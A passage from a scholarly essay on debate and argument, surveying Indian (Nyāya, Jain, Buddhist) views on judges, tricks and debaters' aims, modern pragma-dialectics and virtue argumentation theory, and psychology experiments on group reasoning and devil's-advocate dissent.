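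Vācaspati has some defence, because people are often right to keep a belief, especially a well-tested one, when they can't immediately answer an argument against it, as Aristotle said about Zeno and the stadium. But that doesn't justify deceiving others about how well one can defend the belief. The Brahmin could tell the king that he thinks the argument is mistaken but can't yet say where. That might not work, but it is true, and it gives the king a more accurate idea of how the debate stands than the joke does.

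Both sides can also claim this permission. A Buddhist monk at the same court could believe just as sincerely that the Brahmin was conceited, wanted the king's money and was leading him into error. If sincere people may use tricks in an emergency, both men may, and the better trickster will win whether or not he is right. Good motives affect how much one should blame the Brahmin, but his quibble has the same effect on the king's judgement whatever his motives. The king may also learn from it that people settle such questions by quibbling.

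Using a trick is also a considerable risk for the Brahmin's own side. If someone at court spots it, the king will probably conclude that the Vedas have no better defence. That conclusion would hurt a doctrine with good arguments more than one without any.

Under Dharmakīrti's rules, the Brahmin wouldn't have to make this choice, provided that someone competent applied them. If the speaker's reasons are bad and nobody can say why, the debate falls under the fifth row of the table and has no winner. The Brahmin could stay silent without giving the speaker a victory, and come back when he had thought of the answer. But the king would have to see for himself that the reasons were bad, and Vācaspati's case depends on the king being unable to do so.

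## Jain theorists: judges and rules matched to the debaters' aims

Dharmakīrti's conditions of victory work only if the judge can recognise a sound proof, but they don't ensure that the judge can. Philosophers of Jainism, an Indian religion that rivalled both Buddhism and the Brahmin schools, said more about who should judge. They also thought that whether a debate needs judges depends on what the debaters want.

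Vādi Devasūri, a twelfth-century Jain author, explained how judges and rules are matched to the debaters' aims in the last chapter of his *Pramāṇanayatattvāloka*, a treatise on knowledge and logic. In 1611 Śubhavijaya Gani copied about half of the chapter's twenty-three sūtras into a manual for beginners. Kansara summarises the manual in English in *Syādvāda-Bhāṣā of Subhavijaya Gani*.

### Three kinds of debater

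Vādi Devasūri describes a debate as a dispute over two claims that can't both be true, in which each side argues for one claim by refuting the other. The person who starts the debate may be a victory-seeker, who wants to establish his own contention by defeating someone. Or he may want to settle what is true, either for himself, as a pupil usually would, or for others, as a teacher would.

Vādi Devasūri lets a debater's aim affect who else must be present, but he holds all debaters to the same rules of argument. In Kansara's summary, the two debaters are like wrestlers, one of whom begins and the other answers, and each must prove his own position and refute the other's by sound means of knowledge. The Nyāya authors, by contrast, had allowed debaters who sought victory extra moves, including quibbles.

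Someone who wants to settle the truth for others is hard to tell from a victory-seeker, because he thinks he already has the truth and wants the other person to give up a different view. If they turned out to be wrong, he would presumably change his mind, while the victory-seeker would look for a better-sounding argument, but nobody can see this difference while they are winning.

### When a debate needs judges

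A full debate has a proponent, an opponent, an assembly whose members act as judges, and a president. Some pairs of debaters need all four, while others need only two or three. Vādi Devasūri requires judges because, he says, nobody can settle victory and defeat without them.

This reason applies whenever at least one debater wants to win. If that debater claims he has won and his opponent denies it, they can't settle the matter between themselves, however sincere the opponent is. A teacher and a pupil who both want the truth don't need to settle who won, though they might still ask a third person for help if they got stuck.

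Later Nyāya authors came to much the same view. Sudo reports that Varadarāja, in the twelfth century, and Śaṅkaramiśra, in the fifteenth, thought friendly debates needed neither judges nor a president. In their view, people who want the truth don't seek the honours a president hands out, and they already have all the qualities of a judge. Vācaspati had earlier thought judges unnecessary in a friendly debate, but saw no reason to send them away if they happened to be there.

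The claim that truth-seekers already have a judge's qualities is too generous. Varadarāja himself wanted judges who knew both sides' doctrines and could understand, remember and explain what other people had said. Wanting the truth doesn't give anyone these abilities. If the claim were right, Ada and Ben would have needed no judges in the version where they are sincere and like each other, yet in that version they got a clean well closed. Although neither was trying to win, they badly needed someone to notice that Ada's figure proved nothing.

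The rule for ending a friendly debate has the same weakness. Two truth-seekers should continue until they determine the truth or run out of arguments. If they can't determine it, they may debate again as many times as they are able to. This suits hard questions, because a pupil who runs out of things to say today hasn't lost and can come back next week. But the debaters decide when they have determined the truth, and Ada and Ben would have decided that they had after about a minute.

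### What the judges have to be like

Sudo translates three lists of what judges should be like. Madhva, a thirteenth-century philosopher, belonged to Vedānta, another Brahmin school.

| | Varadarāja (Nyāya) | Vādi Devasūri (Jain) | Madhva (Vedānta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Odd, at least three | – | One, or an odd number |
| Learning | Know both doctrines; can understand, remember and explain what others say | Know both doctrines; learned, bright, with a good memory | Skilled in all the sciences |
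| Temper | Free from passion and hatred | Patient and impartial | Free from passion and hatred; devoted to the god Viṣṇu |
| Accepted by | Both debaters | Both debaters | – |

Nyāya authors had asked much the same of partners in discussion. Sudo observes that medieval authors said little about the qualities of debaters, because a debater's suitability came to depend on whether his inference was valid. They said much more about judges, since a hostile debate needs good ones. So the theorists still relied on character, but now on that of the judges rather than the debaters.

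That is an improvement, because good judges are easier to find than good debaters. Even if everyone else is vain, a town needs only three learned and impartial people, and it can pick them from those with nothing to gain from the result. It can also use the same judges again and learn over time whether they are fair. This is closer to the long observation Plato wanted than anything a debater could learn about a stranger.

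The requirement that both debaters accept the judges is a clever procedural rule because it lets a debater refuse a judge he suspects of bias without having to prove it. Under this rule, the monk in Jayanta's play could have objected that all the arbiters believed in the Vedas. The rule is less effective against a debater who holds out for a judge he thinks he can fool, and if each side refuses everyone the other proposes, the debate cannot take place.

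Madhva's list shows why the debaters' consent matters. He says judges should be devoted to Viṣṇu because all virtuous people are. A Jain or a Buddhist could be as fair as anyone and still fail this test. Jain and Buddhist debaters would also have good reason to distrust judges who passed it.

Consent doesn't guarantee that the judges are right. Varadarāja asks for an odd number of judges, so he seems to expect that learned people without passion or hatred will still sometimes disagree. Socrates argued that an umpire would have to be wiser than the debaters. The Jain list requires less, and a judge who knows both doctrines well could still miss the flaw in a new argument.

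Under Vādi Devasūri's rules, the judges get the debaters to accept the usual form for the points at issue, and they decide who speaks first. They look for the merits and faults in each side's arguments. When necessary, they stop the debate by revealing the truth, and at the end they declare the result truthfully.

The duty to reveal the truth is unusual, and it lets judges contribute something neither debater has said. A judge who had heard about the supper at the inn, for example, could have told the council when Ada and Ben wouldn't. But judges can reveal only what they happen to know, and they may end a useful debate by announcing something they wrongly believe.

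The judges decide whether a debater has lost, and the president enforces their decision. Vādi Devasūri wants the president to have intelligence, authority, lordliness, patience and impartiality. Later Nyāya authors describe him as someone like a king, who can confer honour on a debater. He needs lordliness because people who argue to win may drop the rules when the rules get in their way, and someone with a king's power can make a losing debater stop talking.

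### Whether debate belongs to the dispassionate

Nyāya authors reserved the word *vāda* for discussion between dispassionate people. Jain philosophers objected, according to Gupta in *Deshbhushanji Aacharya Abhinandan Granth*. In the eighth century, Akalaṅka used *vāda* and *jalpa* as synonyms, defining both as effective speech (*samartha-vacana*). He considered wrangling a counterfeit of debate.

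Prabhācandra, who lived in the tenth and eleventh centuries, based his argument on the Nyāya school's definition of discussion. Like Uddyotakara, he thought the phrase about settled tenets brought in one point of defeat. The requirement of a five-part proof brings in seven more, which are leaving a part out, adding too much, and five kinds of fallacious reason. Prabhācandra thought that a conversation between dispassionate people should have no points of defeat. Since the Nyāya definition contains eight, he concluded that it describes a debate between people who want to win.

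Jayanta's lenient treatment of such faults suggests an answer, because a fault turns a conversation into a contest only if someone claims victory because of it. Prabhācandra has a stronger point if he means that the form of a debate doesn't reveal the debaters' motives.

Jain philosophers ruled out quibbles and misleading objections in debate. Hemacandra, a contemporary of Vādi Devasūri, held in his *Pramāṇamīmāṃsā* that the only legitimate kind of debate takes place before judges and without tricks. His view of tricks is close to Dharmakīrti's. Solomon (1988), in *Hemacandra's Pramāna-Mimamsa*, describes him as having studied the logic of every school and willingly taken ideas from outside his own.

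A single standard of argument also makes mistakes about motive less harmful. A Nyāya debater who wrongly took an honest Buddhist for a victory-seeker might answer him with a quibble, and neither would learn anything. A debater who followed Hemacandra would give the Buddhist a proper argument even if he made the same mistake.

Gupta, however, also describes a Jain form of written debate in which a debater seeking victory handed the opponent a *patra*, a statement with its words disguised to make it hard to read. In one example, which Jain authors attributed to Nyāya and Vaiśeṣika thinkers, an argument that the world has an intelligent cause looks like a string of nonsense syllables. Gupta has not found such writing in the surviving texts of any other Indian school, and considers it the most extreme form of aggressive debate.

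A *patra* contains a real argument for anyone who can decode it, so it isn't a quibble. But it tests the opponent's skill at puzzles, which has nothing to do with whether the world has an intelligent cause. Even under the *Nyāyasūtra*, which tolerates tricks, a debater reaches a point of defeat by saying something that neither the opponent nor the audience can understand.

### A visitor to the hermitage

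To fit the arrangements to the debaters' aims, someone must know those aims before the debate starts. In a passage translated by Sudo, Jayanta describes a case where nobody does. A respected teacher is explaining the truth to his pupils in his hermitage when a stranger arrives who has learned a little, and learned it badly. The stranger calls him a poor man and says with a laugh that logic is for simpletons and has nothing to do with the Vedas or release from rebirth. The teacher can't remember the proper proof. If he doesn't answer, his pupils will say that another sage has beaten him, and other people will stop believing what he teaches. Jayanta concludes that the teacher should defeat the stranger, by cheating if necessary.

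Under Vādi Devasūri's scheme, the lesson needed no judges until the stranger arrived. The pupils couldn't serve as judges because the stranger would never accept them. The teacher could say that he would gladly debate once they both agreed on an assembly. This would be much better than cheating, and it would give him time to remember the proof. But it might not save his reputation, since the stranger could leave at once and tell everyone that the famous logician had been afraid of him.

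This stranger's rudeness reveals his aim. A more careful victory-seeker would say he had come to learn. If the teacher believed him, they would debate without judges, which a victory-seeker with weak arguments would prefer. The scheme therefore gives the debaters who most need watching a reason to pretend they want to learn.

The obvious remedy is to call in judges whenever either debater asks for them. Unneeded judges do little harm to two sincere people, but a sincere person facing a cheat may lose a great deal without them. However, an audience can change what people want. Gorgias might have stopped arguing with Socrates if a crowd hadn't been waiting to hear more, and a pupil who would admit a mistake to his teacher may defend it in front of an assembly. So Vādi Devasūri was probably right not to require judges for every pair.

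### Jain philosophers in the debating hall

Jains were a minority who often had to argue with people from other traditions, so they couldn't count on friendly partners. Gorisse (2020) writes in *Jain Philosophers in the Debating Hall of Classical India* that by about the seventh century, Indian philosophers of different schools broadly agreed on what counts as a satisfactory justification. The core of a justification was an inference designed so that anyone, of any school, should recognise its conclusion as knowledge. A philosopher who asserted a thesis was committed to defending it in a highly regulated debate.

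A shared standard like this makes impartial judges possible. If a Jain and a Buddhist had no common idea of what a good reason is, a judge would have to accept one side's view. But Gorisse adds that the schools argued over how to describe and test a valid justification, and used that dispute to advance their own views of the world and of what people can know.

Each tradition's stories about these debates often end with a conversion, and Gorisse notes that the convert is regularly a royal patron. Śubhavijaya Gani's own teacher, Hīravijayasūri, is famous among Jains as the man who enlightened the Mughal emperor Akbar. Because the winning side told these stories, they are better evidence of what the debaters hoped to gain than of who had the better argument. A king who presided over a debate was supposed to be impartial, but debaters also hoped to win his support, so they had good reason to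 work out what would please him.

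## Modern argumentation theory: rules of discussion or virtues of the arguer

Vādi Devasūri thought that a debate needed judges to settle who won and who lost. The ideal discussion in Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's pragma-dialectics has no judges. The two debaters apply the rules themselves and have to agree on the result. In the 2000s, the philosophers Daniel Cohen and Andrew Aberdein proposed virtue argumentation theory, which starts from the people arguing rather than the rules.

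### Four stages and ten rules

In *Brothers in arms*, Gascón (2017) explains pragma-dialectics to combine it with a theory of virtue. A critical discussion has a protagonist, who defends a claim, and an antagonist, who doubts it. In the confrontation stage, they find out that they disagree. In the opening stage, they decide who will defend what, which rules they will follow and what they both already accept. In the argumentation stage, the protagonist gives reasons and the antagonist criticises them. In the concluding stage, they agree on the outcome, and either the protagonist withdraws the claim or the antagonist withdraws the doubt.

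Suppose Ada says the well made people ill and Ben only doubts it. Ben has nothing to prove, and Ada must withdraw her claim if she can't answer his doubt. But if Ben says the well is not to blame, he has also made a claim and must defend it if she asks.

The ten rules are all prohibitions, and they fall into five groups:

| Subject | What debaters may not do |
|---|---|
| Freedom and burden of proof (rules 1, 2) | Stop each other from stating or doubting a claim; refuse to defend their own claim when asked |
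| The other side's views (3, 5, 6) | Attack a claim the other side hasn't made; invent the other side's unstated premises or disown their own; misrepresent what both sides accept |
| Quality of reasoning (4, 7, 8) | Offer irrelevant support; present an invalid argument as logically conclusive; rely on an unsuitable pattern of argument, or misapply a suitable one |
| Result (9) | Keep a claim they have failed to defend; keep doubting one that the other side has defended conclusively |
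| Language (10) | Speak unclearly or ambiguously; misinterpret the other side on purpose |

The patterns of argument in the third group are for reasoning that isn't strictly logical, such as relying on an expert or comparing two similar cases.

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst wrote rules about what people say, because "internal states of mind are not accessible" and it is unclear how far people are answerable for them. This protects participants whom others dislike. A Nyāya teacher could refuse to hold a discussion with an envious pupil, but under these rules the pupil may question anything the teacher claims, and the teacher has to answer. The pupil's envy is no reason to dismiss a mistake he has found.

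### Why these ten

According to van Eemeren and Grootendorst, a sound rule must help debaters resolve their disagreement (problem validity), and the debaters must accept it (conventional validity). By "resolve" they mean that both sides reach the same conclusion through an orderly exchange of arguments and criticism. They distinguish this from merely settling a disagreement, for example by taking a vote.

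A rule can pass one test and fail the other. In the *Euthydemus*, Clinias accepts the sophists' rule about answering yes or no, so the rule passes the second test, but it fails the first because it keeps him from drawing the distinctions he needs. Socrates' rule of short answers passes the first test but initially fails the second, because Protagoras doesn't accept it until the whole company presses him.

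For the first test, Van Eemeren and Grootendorst proposed asking which fallacies each rule prevents. But they also define a fallacy as a breach of the rules, so every rule prevents some fallacy by definition. Gascón credits the philosopher Eugen Octav Popa with exposing this circularity in 2016. One way to avoid it is to look at what goes wrong when people break a particular rule. If Ben may not question Ada, nobody counts the healthy people and the council closes a clean well, which is a bad result whether or not anyone calls the breach a fallacy. But this defence needs a separate argument for each rule, and the argument will be stronger for some rules than for others.

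The second test lets the debaters choose which patterns of argument to allow, and their agreement lasts only as long as their discussion. Two astrologers could therefore agree to accept star signs as evidence. Gascón thinks the rules get their authority from a shared practice of arguing, which a society develops over a long time, rather than from the consent of two particular people. On this view, astrologers who depart too far from that practice are arguing badly, whatever they have agreed. But a long practice can be mistaken too. Nyāya philosophers and Dharmakīrti's followers both argued with great care, yet Nyāya required a debater to state his thesis, while Dharmakīrti's followers considered it a fault.

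### What the rules take for granted

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst never claimed that following the rules was enough to resolve every disagreement. They called the rules first-order conditions and added second-order conditions, which concern the debaters' state of mind, and third-order conditions, which concern their social circumstances. For example, the rules would entitle a barmaid who served the supper at Ben's inn to mention it. If she would lose her job for doing so, she may keep quiet, and the rules are useless to her until her circumstances change.

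The second-order conditions are vaguer. In some passages that Gascón quotes, they require little more than a willingness to follow the rules. In others, debaters must also be able to reason validly and weigh competing lines of argument. In 1988, van Eemeren and Grootendorst described the right sort of debater as someone who opposes dogma and doesn't think anyone infallible, a member of the philosopher Karl Popper's ideal "Open Society".

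Being willing to follow the rules is not enough, because people break them without noticing. Gascón cites an experiment, described by the psychologist Jonathan Evans, in which people judged whether conclusions necessarily followed from their premises. Only 56% accepted valid arguments whose conclusions were hard to believe, while 71% accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Someone who reasons this way will present invalid arguments in good faith. People also see bias in others more readily than in themselves, so an honest debater may sincerely accuse an opponent of bias, even though an accusation that discredits the opponent breaks the first rule.

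Following the philosopher Vasco Correia, Gascón concludes that honesty and effort can't solve this problem and that debaters need virtues. He suggests intellectual humility and self-vigilance, the habit of allowing for one's own likely errors. His evidence that these would work is thin. He reports the psychologist Emily Pronin's finding that explaining the effects of biases to people does little good. Teaching them that biases are unconscious and can't be found by looking inward tends to stop them from thinking themselves exempt. But this doesn't show that they reason better, since people can know they are probably biased and still reason badly.

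Evans's results also suggest a remedy that doesn't require virtue. He thinks people may check the logic of an argument only when they dislike its conclusion. If so, a debater needs an opponent who dislikes the conclusion. The first two rules give that opponent the right to object and to get an answer.

### The virtues of an arguer

Virtue theorists usually mention open-mindedness, humility, and a willingness to listen and take unfamiliar positions seriously. Aberdein's list also includes fair-mindedness and intellectual empathy, roughly the ability to see a question as the other person does. Gascón suggests that argumentative virtue could mean caring about the practice of supporting claims with reasons, and he considers indifference to this practice the worst vice. By that standard, someone who argues to win but chooses his reasons carefully is a better arguer than someone who will say anything.

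The best argument for virtues is that an arguer carries them from one discussion to the next. Under the first rule, a debater who has just lost may put forward the same claim to the same person again, and one who has just won may attack the claim he defended. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst accept this, though they doubt that the other person would want to continue. A ban would be hard to justify, since the loser may have thought of a better argument overnight. But a sealioner can use the same right every day for a year. To tell him apart from someone with honest second thoughts, we have to look at how he behaves across many discussions, and Gascón thinks a theory of virtue is the right tool for this.

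Cohen adds that it may be wrong to argue at all at certain times, with certain people or about certain topics. The pragma-dialectical rules are little help in deciding this, because they apply to people who are already in a discussion. The Belgian host who kept asking Sachli Gholamalizad whether her experiences of racism were real might have followed all ten rules, but a more perceptive man would have noticed how his questions were affecting her and stopped.

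Virtue theorists can also explain why a bad move succeeds. If a debater silences someone with a threat, pragma-dialecticians fault only the person who made the threat. Ouyang (2024), in *Pragma-Dialectics Meets Virtue*, follows Aberdein in also faulting the person who gave in, for lacking intellectual courage. This criticism is useful to someone who yields too easily, as the sincere Ben did when he conceded because he hated to look greedy, but it is unfair to the barmaid, who has good reason to be afraid. Ouyang mentions the view that a woman's patience in an abusive marriage is no virtue, and one could similarly object to expecting courage from people for whom it is too dangerous.

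### Personal attacks

Cohen wrote that a good argument is "one that has been conducted virtuously". He used "argument" to mean the whole exchange between two people, and few would deny that it goes better if they are fair and open-minded. Aberdein thinks that virtues can also account for the quality of an argument in the narrower sense of a set of premises offered in support of a conclusion.

In 2013, the philosophers Tracy Bowell and Justine Kingsbury objected that a theory like this risks committing the *ad hominem* fallacy, rejecting an argument because of who makes it. They accept that facts about a speaker can be a reason to doubt his claims, but not to reject his argument. If Ben says he cleaned the well last week, the council has only his word for it, so his financial interest is a reason to check. But if he argues from the number of healthy people who drink from the well, anyone can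 count them, so his interest is irrelevant.

Aberdein would allow a personal attack when, and only when, it points out a vice of arguing, as with Aristotle's obstructive answerer. Taken strictly, this test forbids some relevant attacks and allows some irrelevant ones. It forbids mentioning that Ben owns a well, which isn't a vice but is a good reason to check his word. It allows pointing out that someone is closed-minded, even though a closed-minded person can give an excellent argument and the remark doesn't show that anything is wrong with it.

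Gascón would generally forbid debaters to discuss each other's character, because they might do that instead of answering the arguments. But he makes an exception, which fits Ben better, for arguments where listeners have to trust the speaker to provide all the relevant evidence. Suppose Ben argued that the illness must have been bad luck, because the well is clean and nobody knows of any other cause. That argument depends on his honesty about what he knows, so the council would be right to ask about his character.

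### Whether a virtuous arguer can argue badly

Siegel (2023), in *Arguing with Arguments*, objects more broadly that vicious people can give good arguments and virtuous people can give terrible ones. For Siegel, an argument's quality depends on how well its premises support its conclusion, not on who puts it forward or whether anyone ever does.

In *Virtues Suffice for Argument Evaluation*, Aberdein (2023) replies with a more careful definition, adapted from the philosopher David Godden: an argument is good if and only if a virtuous arguer, arguing virtuously, would use it. Ben's count of the healthy people meets this definition even if Ben is greedy, because an honest man would have used it too. The definition also avoids the *ad hominem* problem, since the council can apply it without knowing anything about Ben.

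Siegel (2024), in *Arguing About Arguing with Arguments*, answers with the example of John, a virtuous man at a roulette table where red has come up ten times in a row. John considers the matter humbly and with an open mind, and decides to bet on black because he thinks another red is so unlikely. He has committed the gambler's fallacy, since the earlier spins don't affect the next one. His argument is bad even though he showed all the usual virtues.

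Aberdein could say that John wasn't really arguing virtuously. Aberdein borrows the moral philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's idea of turning each virtue into a rule, such as "do what is honest", and he wants some of these rules to cover logic. John would then have broken one of these logical rules. This saves the definition, but one must first know how chance works to work out what a virtuous person would say about roulette, and anyone who knows that can judge John's argument without thinking about virtue.

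Aberdein more or less accepts this. He expects that he and Siegel would evaluate particular arguments in very similar ways, and he offers virtue as the reason people ought to use those standards. Siegel doesn't think people need a further reason, because they should believe what their reasons support. Whoever is right, a judge would have to examine the premises.

Turning virtues into rules shows how far a chair can enforce them. Aberdein quotes a list of such rules by the philosopher Juli Thorson. A chair could insist on her rule to try to answer the other person's major objections, but could only recommend her rule to seek truth instead of victory.

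Aberdein also suggests that when an opponent has granted the premises of a good argument, a debater should press the conclusion only if doing so doesn't hinder "intellectual flourishing". This principle might have protected the young man in the *Republic* who lost his principles after a sound refutation, whereas the pragma-dialectical rules would not have. But Vācaspati's Brahmin could also appeal to flourishing, because he was sure that the king would be worse off for accepting the speaker's argument, even though he had no way of knowing this.

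### Two racists who follow the rules

Siegel and his colleague John Biro have also criticised pragma-dialectics for decades. In an example from 2008, which Gascón quotes, two white racists discuss whether to vote for a black candidate. One of them plans to, because the candidate reminds him of his father. The other reminds him of what they both believe about the abilities of black people. He changes his mind, and they agree. They have followed the rules and resolved their disagreement, but the conclusion depends on a prejudice and isn't justified. (The first man's reason for voting the other way wasn't much good either.)

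Pragma-dialecticians mostly reply that this isn't their job. Bart Garssen and Jan Albert van Laar leave the assessment of premises to other disciplines and the choice of common ground to the debaters. In *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma*, Siegel and Biro (2010) consider this in effect a concession. In a passage Siegel quotes from *A Reaction to Critique from the Epistemological Sidelines*, Garssen (2023) says that pragma-dialectics tests whether claims can withstand criticism and is not preoccupied with justifying them.

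Siegel also discusses a bolder reply from van Eemeren, who said that starting points are reasonable only if they have passed critical tests, so debaters who understood the theory properly wouldn't rely on unjustified ones. But the two racists will never test their premise, because neither doubts it. The rules let debaters question anything but don't require them to question what they agree on. Van Eemeren admitted in a note that debaters may end up rejecting good arguments and accepting bad ones.

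Siegel and Biro are right that people can follow the rules and still reach an unjustified conclusion. But the example is nearly as much of a problem for virtue theorists. They can say that a fair-minded person wouldn't share the prejudice, but in a town where everyone shares it, two people might listen carefully and readily admit their mistakes, and still never encounter a reason to doubt it.

The two racists have no one to disagree with them. If the candidate's sister joined the discussion, the rules would entitle her to question the premise and oblige the men to defend it, which they couldn't do. She would benefit more from those rules than from the men's humility. But the men would first have to let her in, which depends on their character or on the third-order conditions.

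### Rules with a minimum of virtue

Gascón wants to keep both theories. In his 2017 article, he proposes that pragma-dialecticians judge what people say in a discussion, and that virtue theorists explain the second-order conditions and how people come to meet them. In *Beyond reasonableness* (2024), he is more specific about those conditions, arguing that debaters need a basic degree of virtue before they can have a fruitful discussion, and that people are referring to this basic virtue when they call someone reasonable.

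Gascón also finds the pragma-dialectical idea of reasonableness too narrow to support all the rules. It defines reasonable people as those who reject dogma, accept that they may be wrong and are willing to discuss things. A sealioner could pass for reasonable under this definition because he is always willing to discuss things. Gascón would add other virtues, including intellectual empathy and honesty, which a sealioner lacks.

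A basic degree of virtue is much easier to find than Plato's philosophical nature or the dispassion Jayanta required. Someone still has to judge who has it, so the proposal seems more useful for educating debaters than for choosing them. A teacher has years to encourage good habits, and a pupil who falls short can keep practising.

Other work extends the combination to prejudice and strong feelings. *The Potentiality of a Virtuous Pragma-Dialectics* (2024) presents virtues as a remedy for both, and as a way to help debaters persuade without becoming unreasonable. Ouyang explains how prejudice can make an honest person break the rules. A debater may, without realising it, give someone's reasons less credit because of the speaker's race or sex, which is irrelevant to the claim. Fear of looking ignorant can also make people drop out of a discussion. Ouyang recommends empathy and fair-mindedness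 against prejudice, and self-control against emotional attachment to one's own position. However, Ouyang offers little evidence that people who try to be fair-minded succeed.

Virtues also give less detailed guidance than the ten rules. Someone who resolves to be fair may not realise, without the rules, that he has to defend a denial as well as an assertion, or that he may not treat a disputed premise as agreed. But an honest Ben would have told the council about the supper without an order, and it is hard to write a rule that would have made him mention it. A chair could order both debaters to disclose everything relevant, but could enforce the order only by finding out what they knew.

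Prejudice may be easier to handle with a rule, at least in written debates. If the judge doesn't know who wrote the arguments, he can't mark anyone down for race or sex, however prejudiced he is. But he also wouldn't know that the man defending the well owned it.

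## Experiments with people: sincere dissent, assigned dissent and arguing to win

Plato and Jayanta wrote the debates they used as evidence, so they could decide how everyone in them behaved. Psychologists can have real people follow the same procedure and vary what those people want, or what their partners think they want. But most of these experiments are short and change only a person's goal or role for the occasion, and nobody has run the thirty years of testing that Plato described.

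### Groups and the four cards

The best-known evidence that argument helps people find the truth comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. People see four cards, for example A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most people choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. Ada made a similar mistake when she counted the sick people who drank from the well and forgot the healthy ones.

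In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to 143 students, some alone and others in small groups. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* compares their result with those of two other studies. *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) describes a much larger version with 500 online groups of about three people. Each person answered alone, discussed the puzzle in a chat and then answered again. Most participants were paid workers who got a bonus for the right answer, but 18 groups were volunteers from a university psychology department.

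| Participants | Correct alone | Correct with discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Moshman and Geil's students | 9% | 70% |
| One other study | 9% | 50% |
| Another study | 20% | 63% |
| Online psychology volunteers | 19% | 57% |
| Online paid workers | 11% | 32% |

In 43.8% of the online groups that ended with a correct answer, nobody had found it alone, so those groups weren't just copying a member who already knew it. The psychology volunteers also wrote about 40% more messages than the paid workers, which Karadzhov and colleagues attribute to greater dedication. That may help explain why the volunteers did better, although they were also better at the puzzle to begin with.

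The online study had no comparison group of people who thought again by themselves, so a second attempt may account for some of the improvement. The researchers also discarded 160 conversations that were too short, were of poor quality or had too few active members, which probably makes discussion look more useful than it is. *Thinking together*, a 2026 study of fake news, included a comparison group who worked alone. People judged news items before and after either discussing them in a group or writing down their own arguments, and group discussion improved their recognition of fake news. But everyone in the discussions was aiming for accuracy, so the study can't show what would have happened if some had wanted to win.

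Agreement turned out to be a poor sign that a group was right. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, re-scored 100 of the online groups. In 11 of them everybody ended with the right cards, and in 13 everybody ended with the same wrong ones. In the rest, people still disagreed, or a silent member's old answer differed from the others. The 13 groups agreed on a mistake even though their members had no reason to deceive each other and could earn money by being right. Socrates' claim to Callicles, that anything the two of them agreed on must be true, would therefore not hold for these groups.

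### How biased people can correct each other

In *Reasoning as a social competence*, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber start from the contrast between individuals and groups on Wason's puzzle, which they think shows what reasoning is for. According to their argumentative theory, people evolved the ability to reason so that they could persuade others and judge what others tell them. People reasoning alone mostly look for support for what they already think, and are satisfied with fairly weak support. They are more demanding when someone else gives them a reason for something they don't believe.

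Suppose one student favours the 4 and another the 7. Each looks for reasons for his own choice, so together they search both sides more thoroughly than either would alone. Each also examines the other's reasons more strictly than his own. The bias does no harm, and may even help, as long as they disagree and have to answer each other. If they both favour the 4, they will only find more reasons for it, much as the two racists in Siegel and Biro's example never questioned what they both believed.

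This supports relying on rules, because a rule can make debaters answer each other even though it can't make them unbiased. But the theory still requires listeners to accept a better argument when they hear one. That is easy with the cards. The student who chose the 4 is attached to his answer only because he thought of it first, and he loses nothing by giving it up, whereas Ben would lose his inn if he gave up his position. The people in these experiments all wanted to find the right answer, so the results don't show that the same process works on people who would rather not find it.

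Maciejovsky and Budescu come closer to testing that in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*. They replaced discussion of the puzzle with competitive auctions, in which people had conflicting financial interests. The bidders learned as much as members of cooperating groups and could use what they had learned on new problems, so goodwill wasn't necessary. The researchers attribute the learning to the pooling of information and to feedback from the payoffs. That feedback depends on someone who already knows the right answer and pays accordingly, which gives even a greedy person a reason to learn it.

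### Dissenters who mean it

Aristotle let an answerer defend a claim he didn't believe. Committees do something similar when they appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against whatever the others favour. The name comes from an office the Catholic Church created in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that assigned dissent works as well as real disagreement. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four considered how much compensation to award in a personal injury case, communicating only by computer. The participants all favoured less than $150,000. In some groups, another member appeared to argue for a much larger sum. Some participants thought this was the person's own opinion, while others thought the experimenter had asked the person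 to argue for it. Both saw the same arguments on the computer.

Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate in groups discussing a management problem. The others in the group knew that the advocate agreed with what she was arguing, knew that she disagreed with it, or didn't know what she thought. She followed the same script each time. The sincere dissenter led people to think of more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three advocates did. Even an advocate who was known to believe her own arguments was less effective than the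 sincere dissenter, merely because somebody had asked her to make them.

The sincere dissenter in the second experiment was also an accomplice reading from a script, so the difference must have come from why the others thought she was speaking, not from her real beliefs. Nemeth suggests that role-playing shows no courage, and that people don't bother trying to persuade someone who is only playing a part. A good liar could therefore have the same effect as an honest dissenter. So could someone whom the chair had secretly asked to disagree, though the chair would be deceiving the group, as Vācaspati's Brahmin deceived the king. The experiments counted thoughts and solutions, but having more of them doesn't mean that people ended up nearer the right answer.

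In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied real disagreement by putting 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option, and in others one person differed from the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to ask for information that supports the option they already like, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did. Nobody scripted the arguments here, so the real dissenters may simply have had better ones ready. The study measured what people wanted to read, not whether they chose well.

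A later experiment did have a right answer. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job applicants. Each member knew different facts, and a group could identify the best applicant only by combining them. Groups whose members all preferred the same inferior applicant hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed did better, even when nobody had at first preferred the best applicant. But unlike Ben, the participants had no reason to hide what they knew.

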